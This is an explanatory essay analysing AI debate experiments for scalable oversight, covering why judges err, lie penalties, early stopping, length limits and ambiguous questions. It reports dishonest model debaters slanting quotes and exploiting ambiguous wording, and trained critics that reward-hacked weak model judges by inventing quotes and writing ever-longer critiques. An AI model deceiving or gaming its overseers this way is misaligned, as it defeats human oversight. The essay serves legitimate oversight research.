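If honest debaters never made mistakes, a judge could safely vote against anyone caught in one. But if dishonest debaters are caught three times as often as honest ones, a judge who starts at 50% should be only 75% confident that a caught debater is dishonest. The judge of *Jupiter's Joke* went from 50% to 90%. If the supposed lie was the only reason, as the judge's comment suggests, that jump would be justified only if dishonest debaters were caught in such errors nine times as often as honest ones. This seems unlikely for a misreading that the debater admitted as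 soon as the opponent pointed it out.

The penalty also affects lies and mistakes differently. The debater in *Stalemate in Space* chose to lie, and the threat of an automatic loss might have deterred them. The debater in *Jupiter's Joke* believed the claim about the emeralds, so the threat could only have encouraged them to read more carefully. Once the mistake was exposed, a strict rule would have given them a reason to deny it and hope the judge got confused, because admitting it would have lost them the debate.

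Strict judging also makes accusations more valuable. Michael and colleagues report that some judges voted for the wrong answer because the dishonest debater had convinced them that the honest one had lied.

### Why stronger debaters might justify the penalty

The penalty does have an important purpose, as the prime-counting example shows. The judge can settle that debate by checking one number only because a single false statement loses Alice the game. If the judge treated the statement as a small slip in an otherwise good count, Bob would have no quick way to prove her wrong. A liar could then make many claims and abandon each one when challenged, with little penalty.

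The 2018 digit experiment gives some evidence that making liars commit to an answer helps the honest player. When the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, the honest player won 88.9% of six-pixel games and 85.2% of four-pixel games. When the liar could change digits during the game, those rates fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. But the rule fixed only the liar's final answer, not every supporting claim, so the experiment is weak evidence for punishing a mistake in a supporting claim, such as one about emeralds.

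A heavy penalty also makes lying less attractive. Suppose the opponent exposes a lie with probability *p*, and the lie raises the debater's chance of winning by *g* if it is not exposed and lowers it by *L* if it is. Lying is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL*. If *g* is 20 percentage points and *L* is 10, lying is worthwhile unless the opponent exposes at least two thirds of lies. If *L* is 60 points, that threshold falls to a quarter.

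Michael and colleagues expect the penalty to become more useful as debaters improve. An AI debater that reads the whole story accurately won't make mistakes like putting the emeralds on the wrong planet, so *h* should fall. They don't discuss *d*, which should also fall, because a skilled dishonest debater will avoid claims that a quote can refute and will instead slant its interpretation of real quotes. If *d* falls as fast as *h*, catching a debater in a false statement will be no better a guide to the truth than before. Honest mistakes may also remain common on questions much harder than those about short stories.

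Debates can keep most of the benefit without an automatic loss. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could announce their norms in advance, such as penalising lies and mistakes as heavily as possible. This would at least have warned the debater in *Stalemate in Space*. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters say how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They also want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can justify it. A debater who had called the emeralds' location a guess, instead of writing it in capitals, would have had much less to retract.

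A more careful judge could have avoided both errors without any new rule by considering how much the false statement mattered to the question. In *Jupiter's Joke* it mattered very little. In *Stalemate in Space* it justified distrusting the honest debater's unsupported claims, but the verified quotes about Perat accepting Evelyn and about eluding the probe were still genuine.

### Language models tended to concede the false answer

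The models in the early AI experiments had the opposite tendency, which helped the honest side. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the dishonest debater conceded much more often than the honest one, even though the prompts told both sides not to concede.

Michael and colleagues had already given GPT-4 a similar instruction in 2023. They told it that it could concede supporting claims, but that it was "extremely important" never to concede its answer. In the debate about the spy Pashkov, the dishonest copy followed this instruction and still conceded most of its case. It said that he had deliberately left the invoice in the stolen car, which got the Cubans arrested. This is the main evidence for the true answer, that he was using them as scapegoats. Human judges learned to exploit this habit by asking an AI debater to summarise the whole story or discuss the other answer, which often revealed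 that it was defending the false one.

Concessions were hard to prevent. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant's prompt, concessions affected another 3% of the questions. Concessions also became more common when a critic model suggested improvements to a draft, because its suggestions sometimes required things that a debater with a false answer couldn't provide. The researchers therefore repeated the assigned answer in the prompt and let the debater ignore advice that would weaken its case. With Claude 2.1, inserting a message in which the model appeared to confirm which side it was on also helped.

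The problem was worse on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, where a debater with a wrong answer often conceded or pointed out the errors in its own solution. Khan and colleagues couldn't stop this by changing the prompts. It was one of their reasons for recommending questions about long stories, where even a false answer usually has some supporting quotes.

Researchers also gave the dishonest debater a separate prompt with advice on how to deceive. The judge became more accurate, usually because the debater now knew its answer was wrong and admitted it. A researcher looking only at judge accuracy would have concluded that the procedure had improved. Accuracy would reach 100% if the dishonest debater gave up every time, but that wouldn't help with a real question where neither the researchers nor the model knows which answer is false.

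The size of the distortion depends on how often the dishonest debater concedes. If it concedes in a share *c* of debates and loses all of them, its win rate in the remaining debates is the observed rate divided by 1 − *c*. An observed rate of 12% would rise to about 13% if one debate in ten ended in a concession, and to 16% if one in four did. These adjustments are modest, but they don't account for debaters that grant damaging facts without openly conceding, as GPT-4 did with the invoice.

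Khan and colleagues recommend choosing prompts by how often a debater wins across both sides, not by the judge's accuracy. A debater that stops defending the false answer loses those debates, so its Elo rating falls even as the judge's accuracy rises.

These observations concern models from 2023 and early 2024. Conceding has probably become less of a handicap for dishonest debaters since then. In debates run by Carro and colleagues in 2026, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defending the false answer won about 42% of the time, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had often conceded.

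Concessions help the judge only as long as the dishonest debater makes most of them. Khan and colleagues' comparison of the two sides implies that their models sometimes gave up the true answer too. Concessions also increased after criticism, which suggests that pressure was part of the cause, along with any reluctance to defend a falsehood. A model that gives in to forceful criticism could also abandon a true answer, and a judge who had learned to treat concessions as a sign of the false side would then vote against the true one.

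## The rebuttal does not fit the limits or never comes

The honest debater lost a debate on a story called *The Avenger* without a chance to reply, because the judge ended it after the opening statements. Michael and colleagues published the transcript as an example of "jumping the gun", one of the more common mistakes in their human debates.

### One round of *The Avenger*

The story opens just after the narrator, Robert, has killed a scientist, Peter Karson. It then goes back to explain how Peter came to create Robert, a superhuman being of logic, to fight alien invaders. The question was what a reader can understand about the opening scene by the end of the story. The true answer was that Robert is logical but emotional about the killing, and at odds with himself. The false answer was that cold logic has won him over completely.

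The honest debater quoted the opening scene, where Robert notices that "a tear was trickling down my cheek". The dishonest debater quoted a line from the same scene in which Robert says something inside him is dead, and a much later page on which he refuses his mission and calls himself "a being of logic". The judge raised the probability of the false answer from 50% to 70% and complained that the honest debater relied on "early information". The judge then predicted that there was "likely to be no follow up" and ended the debate.

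Neither reason is good. The question is about the opening scene, so early information is what the judge needs to answer it, and there was no follow-up only because the judge chose not to have one.

The honest debater could have drawn a strong reply from the opponent's own statement. The dishonest debater had explained that the story jumps back in time after the opening, so Robert calls himself a being of logic before he kills Peter and weeps afterwards. A speech from before the killing can't show how he felt about it. The honest debater could also have asked for the missing words, since the dishonest debater had assembled the speech from five fragments and added a word of their own.

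Six (25%) of the 24 misjudged human debates in the earlier error table ended this way, and in another two (8%) the judge stopped right after changing sides.

Michael and colleagues describe the *Avenger* verdict as highly confident and miscalibrated, which seems too harsh for a verdict given at 70%. A well-calibrated judge is wrong in 30% of such verdicts, and the study's data suggest that judges of human debates were, if anything, underconfident below 90%. The judge made a clearer mistake by ending the debate at that point.

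### What another round was worth

The judge's score is logarithmic, with a penalty of 0.05 for each extra round. If the judge of *The Avenger* was right to be 70% confident, the expected score on stopping, before the length penalty, was

0.7 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.7) + 0.3 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.3) ≈ −0.88.

Another round would improve on this if it added more than 0.05 bits of information, where one bit settles a question that starts at 50%. A round that is equally likely to move the judge from 70% up to 82% or down to 58% adds almost exactly 0.05 bits, so the judge should have continued if the replies seemed likely to change the credence by more than about 12 points in either direction.

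Human debates added 0.09 bits per round on average, nearly twice the length penalty for a round. That average includes the opening round, which may be more informative than later ones, so it only roughly indicates the value of a second round. But in *The Avenger* neither debater had yet answered the other, and the judge would probably have learned a good deal from their replies. The judge scored log<sub>2</sub>(0.3), or about −1.74, before the length penalty, while a verdict of 50% would have scored −1.

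The debate about the spy Pashkov in *The Cool War* shows how more rounds can help a judge. This judge was also at 70% for the false answer after one round, but continued for two more and ended at 99% for the true one. The extra rounds took 0.10 off the judge's score but raised the rest of it from −1.74 to about −0.01. However, Michael and colleagues hand-picked both transcripts, and in another of their examples, *Stalemate in Space*, the judge was at 75% for the true answer after two rounds and would have been right to stop there.

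Stopping early also made sense in many of the debates between copies of GPT-4, which added 0.00 bits per round. Judges of those debates scored −1.20 on average, so they would have done better on average by reporting 50% at the start and leaving. After reviewing such sessions, the participants advised judges who weren't learning much to consider ending the debate with low confidence.

Michael and colleagues chose the penalty of 0.05 because a judge who was 90% confident would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two percentage points. They expected judges to continue until they were either very confident or sure they had nothing more to learn. They suggest that judges stopped sooner because reading another round took time and effort, which the researchers had not accounted for. The score gave judges little reason to continue, because they received the same hourly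 pay whatever they scored and competed only for places on a leaderboard.

### What fits into 750 characters

A debater who gets to reply still has to fit the reply within the turn's length limit. In the 2023 experiment, each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so the two together could reveal no more than about 1.8% of an average story per round. The researchers chose these limits after pilot debates in which debaters didn't always fill longer turns and sometimes couldn't fit a complete argument into shorter ones. In the main experiment, the two human debaters together used 1,319 of the 1,500 characters available per round, so they often had little room left.

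In *The Avenger*, the honest debater had space left. It used only about 60% of the turn and half of its quote allowance, while the dishonest debater used its whole quote allowance.

In *The Cool War*, the limits made the debate harder for both sides. The false answer, that Pashkov wants trouble for the Americans, needs only his remark about a "disturbance" near the United States as support. The true answer, that he wants a scapegoat, needs a chain of events. Pashkov pockets an invoice while selling ammunition to the Cubans, then steals a car and leaves the invoice in it, and the police arrest the Cubans. The honest debater started with the arrest. The judge overlooked the mention of arms and asked what an ambulance had to do with the story. The debater explained the ambulance in the second round and reached the planted invoice only in the third. A judge as impatient as the one in *The Avenger*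 would have given the wrong verdict.

The quote limit then hurt the dishonest debater. The judge had twice asked for the whole passage around the "disturbance" remark, and called it the only evidence from that side that mattered. In the third round, the dishonest debater replied that the passage came to 429, over the limit of 250, and quoted as much as would fit. The extract added no evidence for the false answer, but showed Pashkov slipping the invoice into his pocket. The dishonest debater made no other argument that round, so nobody contested the honest debater's quote about the planted invoice, and the judge gave this as a reason for the verdict.

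More space might not have helped the judge. Michael and colleagues also ran the question as a consultancy, in which a human consultant defended the false answer with twice as much room per turn. Over eleven rounds, the judge asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, evidence for the opposite answer and a full summary. The consultant mentioned the pocketed invoice and the arrest but never said that Pashkov had planted the invoice. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding evidence but still ended with 60% confidence in the false answer.

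Longer arguments also made little difference to human judges' accuracy in Khan and colleagues' preliminary experiments. One experiment compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words, and accuracy was between 86% and 92% in every experiment in the series.

Removing the limits can be dangerous when the judge is a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. When critiques had no length limit, they grew longer and longer, and the critics soon won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues warn that it also keeps critics from properly explaining subtle errors.

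### One turn, two turns and no benefit

Two earlier experiments tested very short debates between people and found no benefit. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions from QuALITY. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the story. The writers worked independently, so they didn't respond to each other's arguments.

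The judges were 194 online workers who could look at the story for up to 90 seconds, unlike those in the later experiments, who could not see it at all. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets, and some saw the story, the snippets and the arguments. On the roughly half of the questions where the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, the snippets raised accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%). In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them misleading.

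Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needs rebuttals, so they added a round of them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten writers each rebutted arguments from the first experiment. The judges were the 16 most accurate of 32 freelancers, and they had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment. They judged once after the first round and again after the rebuttals, and could abstain.

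| What the judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Snippets from both rounds | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| First-round snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Snippets, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The counter-arguments left accuracy almost unchanged, and none of the differences between conditions was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, wrong answers fell to 13–14% in every condition, with or without arguments. Poor writing doesn't explain the result, because the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers and 85% of those for wrong ones clearly responded to their target.

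Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why their debates worked better: debaters always had to expect another round, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't read the story. The number of rounds is unlikely to explain much by itself, since their human debates lasted only 2.7 rounds on average. Judges' questions may not explain much either, because Khan and colleagues found human judges equally accurate with and without them. The hidden story seems the most likely reason, because a judge who has five minutes to search the text relies less on a debater to find the right line.

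### Model judges gain little from long debates

Extra rounds sometimes made model judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues ran debates of one to six rounds between copies of GPT-4-Turbo on 400 questions. The model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. As the debates went on, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate a judge, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate.

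Khan and colleagues infer that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive in longer debates, and suggest that better quotes from the honest side would stop the decline. But the copy of GPT-4-Turbo that chose among drafts rated the dishonest debater's arguments as less persuasive in later rounds and the honest debater's as more persuasive, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The weaker judges may instead have lost track of a long transcript.

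Those experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, but in newer ones most of the benefit also comes early. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a small model judged the safety of other models' replies after debates of different lengths. Its agreement with the reference labels was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to 0.72 after five rounds, which may be noise. *MADRAG* (2026), a system in which an advocate and a sceptic argue about an essay's quality, scored essays much less well when a second exchange was added. Neither experiment assigned one side a false answer, so they are evidence about how models handle long debates, not about how well dishonest debaters do in them.

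Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their 2026 debates on code and logic problems and found no measurable change in the judges' performance. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, which was itself a rebuttal because the critic had already read the answer it was criticising. This suggests that judges need one reply but may not need a long exchange. The judge in *The Avenger* stopped after the opening statements, which the debaters wrote without seeing each other's, and so read no reply.

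Arnesen and colleagues found weaker evidence that even a single reply helps. In their 2024 study, they showed the judge two sets of speeches, one for each answer, by advisers who never saw each other's arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and a single adviser, so hearing both sides mattered more than rebuttal. Their debaters were small models, and one published speech repeats the same few words of a quote dozens of times. Better debaters might have gained more from a chance to reply.

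Kenton and colleagues give the clearest case where a second reply helped. They weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. When the critic had the last word, it learned to bluff by inventing quotes and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could answer the critic, both the judge's verdicts and the solver's answers became more accurate, nearly matching the results with the normal judge and no second reply. In early tests with the normal judge, the second reply didn't help. The solver also resorted to capital letters, bold type and accusations in its rebuttals.

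### Would compulsory or unlimited rounds help?

Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of sides. If this rule had reversed all eight verdicts that judges gave too soon, dishonest wins in the human debates would have fallen from about 16% to 10%. The real gain would be smaller, because most lost debates had more than one cause and an extra round can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one, as in *Stalemate in Space*.

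Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds partly to prevent early stopping. Three was also the fewest rounds that let a debater criticise the opponent in one round and defend itself in the next. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, none said they usually decided after the first round, and seven would have found more than three rounds useful. But a dishonest debater can still win when the rounds are compulsory. Carro and colleagues fixed their debates at three turns of at most 100 words each, and the dishonest debater won about 42% of the time. None of these experiments compared judges who had to continue with judges who were free to stop, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

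A fixed number of rounds also means that nobody can answer a lie told in the last one. When both sides write at the same time, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, both final statements go unanswered. The dishonest debater's last false claim about Paul in Tangier got no reply for this reason.

Michael and colleagues therefore recommend that debaters always argue as if another round might follow. In the earlier example of a heavily punished lie, lying was still worthwhile unless the risk of exposure was at least a quarter, and that risk is zero when debaters know the round is the last. If the opponent exposes half of the lies they get to answer, another round must follow at least half the time for the risk to reach a quarter. In the human debates, another round followed about 63% of the time, which would just have been enough.

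This protection depends on a judge who doesn't end the debate too readily, and letting the debaters decide when to stop doesn't solve the problem. Pilot debates without input from the judge continued until both sides agreed to end, but they also often finished too early, because honest debaters who knew the story overestimated how convincing they had been. At other times, the opponent drew them into arguing the same points again.

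Debates of unlimited length would be a poor test of debate, because at 500 characters per round the debaters could reveal the whole of an average story in about 55 rounds, and the judge could then answer the question without their help. Extra rounds also wouldn't help when neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument, however long the debate runs. For debates like *The Avenger*, guaranteeing each side one reply to the other's opening case would fix the problem while adding much less text. Judging from the experiments with model judges, a longer exchange probably wouldn't help much more unless the judge is very weak.

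## The question is ambiguous and the false answer fits one reading

A false answer can also win because it is true under one reading of the question. For *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) read twelve TruthfulQA debates that a model judge got wrong. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to draw popular falsehoods from language models. In six of the debates, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater persuaded the judge to accept a reading that fit the false answer.

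### Debates without a hidden text

This Google DeepMind study came two years before the training experiment in which critics learned to bluff, and has the same lead author. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate works when the judge lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, not just access to a text. They turned nine datasets into questions with two possible answers and used 128 questions from each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article. Five "closed" tasks, including TruthfulQA, had no article, so the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth task used questions about images.

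The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading Google model of early 2024. They wrote at the same time for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn, and submitted whichever of four drafts another copy rated most persuasive. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. A judge had to name one of the two answers without first writing out any reasoning, and did not give a probability.

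Debate beat consultancy on the closed tasks, but it often did no better than the judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate (*p* = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and both Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The error analysis covers only Gemini 1.5 Pro, so some of the wrong verdicts may be on questions it would have answered correctly alone.

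The researchers read 24 of those verdicts. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles where nearly all the failures were the judge's own reasoning mistakes. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA and had more varied causes. The last column of the table is inferred from the researchers' descriptions.

| What went wrong on TruthfulQA | Debates | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a convenient reading | 6 | A clearer question, or a judge who kept to the ordinary reading |
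| The honest debater argued poorly | 2 | A better debater |
| The judge was inattentive and focused on only part of the question | 2 | A more careful judge |
| The judge made a logical error | 1 | A better judge |
| The judge could not settle the dispute without outside facts | 1 | Verified sources |

With only twelve cases, the true share of ambiguous questions among such errors could be between about 21% and 79%. The researchers also don't say how they picked the transcripts.

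### How a convenient reading wins

Kenton and colleagues printed the opening round of a debate from another task, in which the dishonest debater tries a crude version of this move. The question was whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct, and the correct answer is no. According to the article, the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. The dishonest debater quoted this and argued that the cystic duct is a "constituent part" of the common bile duct, and that the two are therefore the same. The honest debater quoted the same sentence to show that they are separate ducts that merge.

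Few people use "the same as" to mean "part of", so a careful judge should reject that argument. Other questions are more ambiguous. In an invented example in the style of TruthfulQA, the question is "Is the Great Wall of China visible from space?", the answer marked correct is "no", and the false answer is "yes".

1. The dishonest debater says that something is visible if a person can see it by any means, and points out that astronauts have photographed the wall from orbit with long lenses.
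2. The honest debater replies that astronauts generally can't pick it out with the naked eye.
3. The dishonest debater agrees, and adds that the question doesn't mention the naked eye.
4. The judge has now heard two true statements. The honest debater seems to have added a condition to the question, so the judge chooses "yes".

Nobody in this debate says anything false about the wall, so the honest debater wouldn't be helped by a better quote, a penalty for lying, or another round of repeating the facts. The best reply is that people usually ask this question because they have heard that the wall is big enough to see from space, and a telephoto lens is irrelevant to that claim.

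Debaters can probably do this more often with TruthfulQA than with most datasets, because its false answers are often popular beliefs that are close to something true. A judge working alone would probably take the question in its ordinary sense, but in a debate one side has a reason to look for another. This may be part of why Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse as a judge after debates, although Kenton and colleagues suggest other reasons. The debaters were no more capable than the judge, and its training had probably prepared it better for answering questions than for judging arguments.

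The two debates in which the judge focused on only part of the question are similar, but there the question was clear and the judge was at fault. If the question had said "visible to the naked eye", a dishonest debater could still have talked only about visibility and hoped the judge would forget the rest.

### When the answer key is wrong

One published TruthfulQA transcript shows a consultancy on how long ago an AI first beat a professional at Go. The consultant, assigned the false answer, said it happened in 1996. When the judge asked for the player's name and a source, the consultant retreated to a vaguer claim about a program called Handtalk in the 1990s. The judge noticed the retreat and chose the answer marked correct, 2016. That answer is also slightly wrong, because AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui in October 2015, a few months before its match against Lee Sedol.

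Michael and colleagues published a worse case in full, the debate about the story *Rx*. The question was what the Red Doctor and the Green Doctor specialize in. The options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown", and "Unknown" was labeled correct in the dataset. In the story, the two services represent medicine and surgery, so both options are wrong.

The dishonest debater, assigned "Blood, Brain", opened by saying that "neither answer is correct" and quoted the line about medicine and surgery. Since the task was to predict which option the question writer had marked, the debater then tried to guess the writer's reasoning. The Red Doctor handles blood tests and puts in a drip, which might suggest blood. The debater admitted that the evidence for the brain was "sparse", but said that someone who had chosen blood for one doctor might choose the brain for the other as a contrast.

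The honest debater falsely claimed that the doctors split their work equally. The judge was "deeply confused" but reasoned that "Unknown" was the default if "Blood, Brain" was wrong, and ended up 60% confident in "Unknown".

The software showed the judge that this was correct, and the debate counts towards the 84% accuracy of the human debates. Yet the dishonest debater gave the only right answer anyone mentioned, and lost partly because they admitted that "Blood, Brain" was wrong. The judge's reasoning was sensible for a game about predicting the answer key, but it doesn't show that debate led the judge to the truth about the story.

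### How much of the error rate comes from the key

The estimate that even a perfect reader would match the key only about 92.5% of the time comes from the debaters' ratings of the marked answers. Michael and colleagues used a scale from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). One rating in ten was a 3, meaning completely ambiguous, while 2s made up 1% of the ratings and 1s made up 2%. The researchers counted each 3 as a 50% chance of being right and the lower ratings as wrong. With these rounded figures, a perfect reader would disagree with the key in

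0.5 × 10% + 1% + 2% = 8%

of cases. That gives a ceiling of 92%, slightly below the researchers' own figure.

The ceiling would be 92.5% if 15% of the questions were coin tosses and a perfect reader got all the others right. If the judges also did no better than chance on that 15%, those questions would account for 7.5 of the 16 percentage points of dishonest wins, and the judges would have been wrong on about 10% of the rest.

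The error tags suggest a smaller effect. Only three (13%) of the 24 misjudged human debates have the "bad question" tag. Adding the two that depended on slight differences in meaning and the one whose answer was only implicit brings the total to at most six, whereas the coin-toss estimate implies about twelve in the whole set of 154 debates.

Michael and colleagues point out that the debaters may have known what the question writer meant even when they thought the writer was wrong. An honest debater could then still win on a faulty question, and the real ceiling would be above 92.5%. The ratings may also be too harsh, because half of them came from people who had just spent several rounds arguing against the marked answer.

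To tell whether the debate or the answer key is at fault, we can ask what well-informed people would choose if they had all the evidence. If they would agree with the key, the debate failed. This is probably true of the invented example about the Great Wall, where most people would take the question to be about the naked eye. If well-informed people would choose the answer marked false, the judge was right and the key was wrong. If they would be evenly split, the best verdict is 50%, which Michael and colleagues' judges could give but Kenton and colleagues' judge could not. Any of these cases could apply to each of the six ambiguous TruthfulQA questions, so we can't assume that debate failed on all six or on none of them.

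Arguing for a false answer can also be a good way to find faulty questions. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes tests at OpenAI in which people debated tricky physics puzzles. Several puzzles looked promising until the researchers tried to construct dishonest arguments for them and realised that the wording left something out and that there was a reasonable case for another answer.

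### Asking which answer is better

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues developed, one debater defends a claim and the other adds an objection. The judge then decides whether the claim with the objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone, and doesn't have to decide whether the claim is simply true.

This would help with the Great Wall question. Adding "but only with a camera" to "yes" clearly improves the answer, so the honest debater would win the point. It would also help with the question about *Rx*, because either debater could object that the doctors' specialties are medicine and surgery. Most published experiments don't allow such corrections, because each debater has to defend one of two answers exactly as the dataset words it.

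The rule doesn't specify whom the answer should help, and a photographer planning a shot from orbit would be better off with "yes". In later physics debates, the same team let debaters ask a separate person, who saw neither the debate nor the answer, what the question meant. That works for a puzzle from a book, because the person can read similar puzzles and work out what the author usually assumes. It's less useful when a stranger asks the question for unknown reasons.

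### Cross-examining a debater who shifts definitions

A debater's argument can also be ambiguous. In one of the physics puzzles, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub.

The dishonest debater's argument relies on two meanings of "the iceberg". If it means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over, because the air no longer displaces any water. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater switches to whichever meaning avoids the current objection. In general, the debater relies on a claim *X* with two readings, one that is true but doesn't support the conclusion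 and one that supports the conclusion but is false.

The honest debater can try to explain the ambiguity to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably within the 250 characters each side had for its argument. The judge also can't punish every ambiguous statement, because with so little space the honest debater will make some too.

Their solution was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent taken from the moment it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient definition. The judge doesn't see the questioning itself. The questioner can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any one of the answers.

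Their example extends the earlier debate about counting primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and supports this by saying that two of them are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, but the total counts 5 twice, once in each half. If it excludes 5, the only one is 7. The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent what "between" means. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the step that adds the halves together.

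A debater who tries to avoid committing to a definition runs a large risk of self-contradiction. If ten copies of the debater choose between two definitions at random, the chance that they all give the same one is only about 0.2%. Even if each copy gives the same definition 90% of the time, at least one will contradict the others in about 65% of cases. Honest debaters face a similar risk. If an honest copy misstates its meaning 5% of the time, ten questions will produce at least one mistake in about 40% of cases, and the opponent can show the judge that answer.

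With perfect players, cross-examination lets a judge who can make only quick checks decide problems in NEXP, a class thought to be larger than PSPACE. The practical evidence is much weaker. Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination seemed promising in several examples, but they worry that a dishonest debater could give evasive answers. They would let the honest debater quote an evasive answer whenever its opponent later relied on the claim being questioned. They also suspect the game has no stable best strategy, because a debater benefits from being consistent with its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model.

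People can't copy themselves, so the researchers imitated the procedure by going back to an earlier round whenever a debater gave an unexpected answer. AI debaters are easy to copy, but Kenton and colleagues still listed cross-examination as future work in 2024.

Cross-examination would not have changed the verdict on the Great Wall. Every copy of the dishonest debater would say that "visible" means visible by any means, and the judge would see no contradiction. Cross-examination forces a debater to keep to one meaning, but it doesn't show which meaning the questioner intended. Most of the ambiguous TruthfulQA debates seem to have been like this, since Kenton and colleagues describe the dishonest debaters as interpreting the question, not as changing definitions halfway through. For those debates, letting the judge choose the better answer is a more relevant reform than cross-examination.

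### Contested and subjective questions

Researchers usually try to keep unclear questions out of debate experiments. Kenton and colleagues, following Khan and colleagues, removed the business ethics questions from a set of exam questions because the answers weren't clearly right or wrong.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested widely disputed claims about COVID-19. Two copies of GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true, and 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views judged the debates. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it, so the dishonest debater still won about 30% of the time. Accuracy after consultancy was 60.0%.

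The topic was controversial, but the answer key was unusually well vetted. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. Rahman and colleagues then had a model screen out claims that couldn't be verified with reliable sources or that depended heavily on the date, and chose the final 121 by hand. The result is good evidence that debate can help people who disagree about facts, but we can infer much less from it about claims where the evidence or the wording leaves the answer open.

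In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues tried to prevent debaters from exploiting ambiguous language. They worried that models trained to be truthful would come to argue the same position in different words, so they required each debater to argue in line with a broader position on the topic. For example, a debater might claim that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. That debater also had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed, and so couldn't fall back on the harmless claim that some research took place.

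Like cross-examination, this commits a debater to a meaning in advance, but it requires someone who already knows which broader position goes with each answer. The dishonest debater still won about 42% of the time with human judges. Some of those wins may reflect faults in the answer key, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and no domain experts checked them.

Subjective questions have no answer key. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) therefore counts a debater as lying when it argues against its own belief, whether or not that belief is true. Under this definition, researchers can measure whether a debater is more persuasive when it is sincere, but not whether the judge was right. The paper argues that debate needs testing on subjective and moral questions before anyone uses it for training, since poor feedback on these questions could teach models to flatter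 people or reinforce their biases.

### When a real user asks a vague question

Avoiding vague questions is reasonable in an experiment, but it would exclude much of the work that debate is meant for. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. Many such tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, which is why a human has to judge the result.

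In the experiments, a debater can settle an ambiguity by guessing what the question writer meant. Michael and colleagues argue that with a real user, the right reading depends on that person's situation, values and reasons for asking. The debaters would have to get this information from a user profile, infer it or ask for it. Michael and colleagues suggest letting debaters question the user before committing to an answer.

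In the Great Wall example, asking whether the user means the naked eye would resolve the ambiguity. Even without that question, a debate could help by showing that the answer is "no" for the naked eye and "yes" for a good camera, which is more informative than either answer alone. The user loses that information if the judge has to pick a winner.

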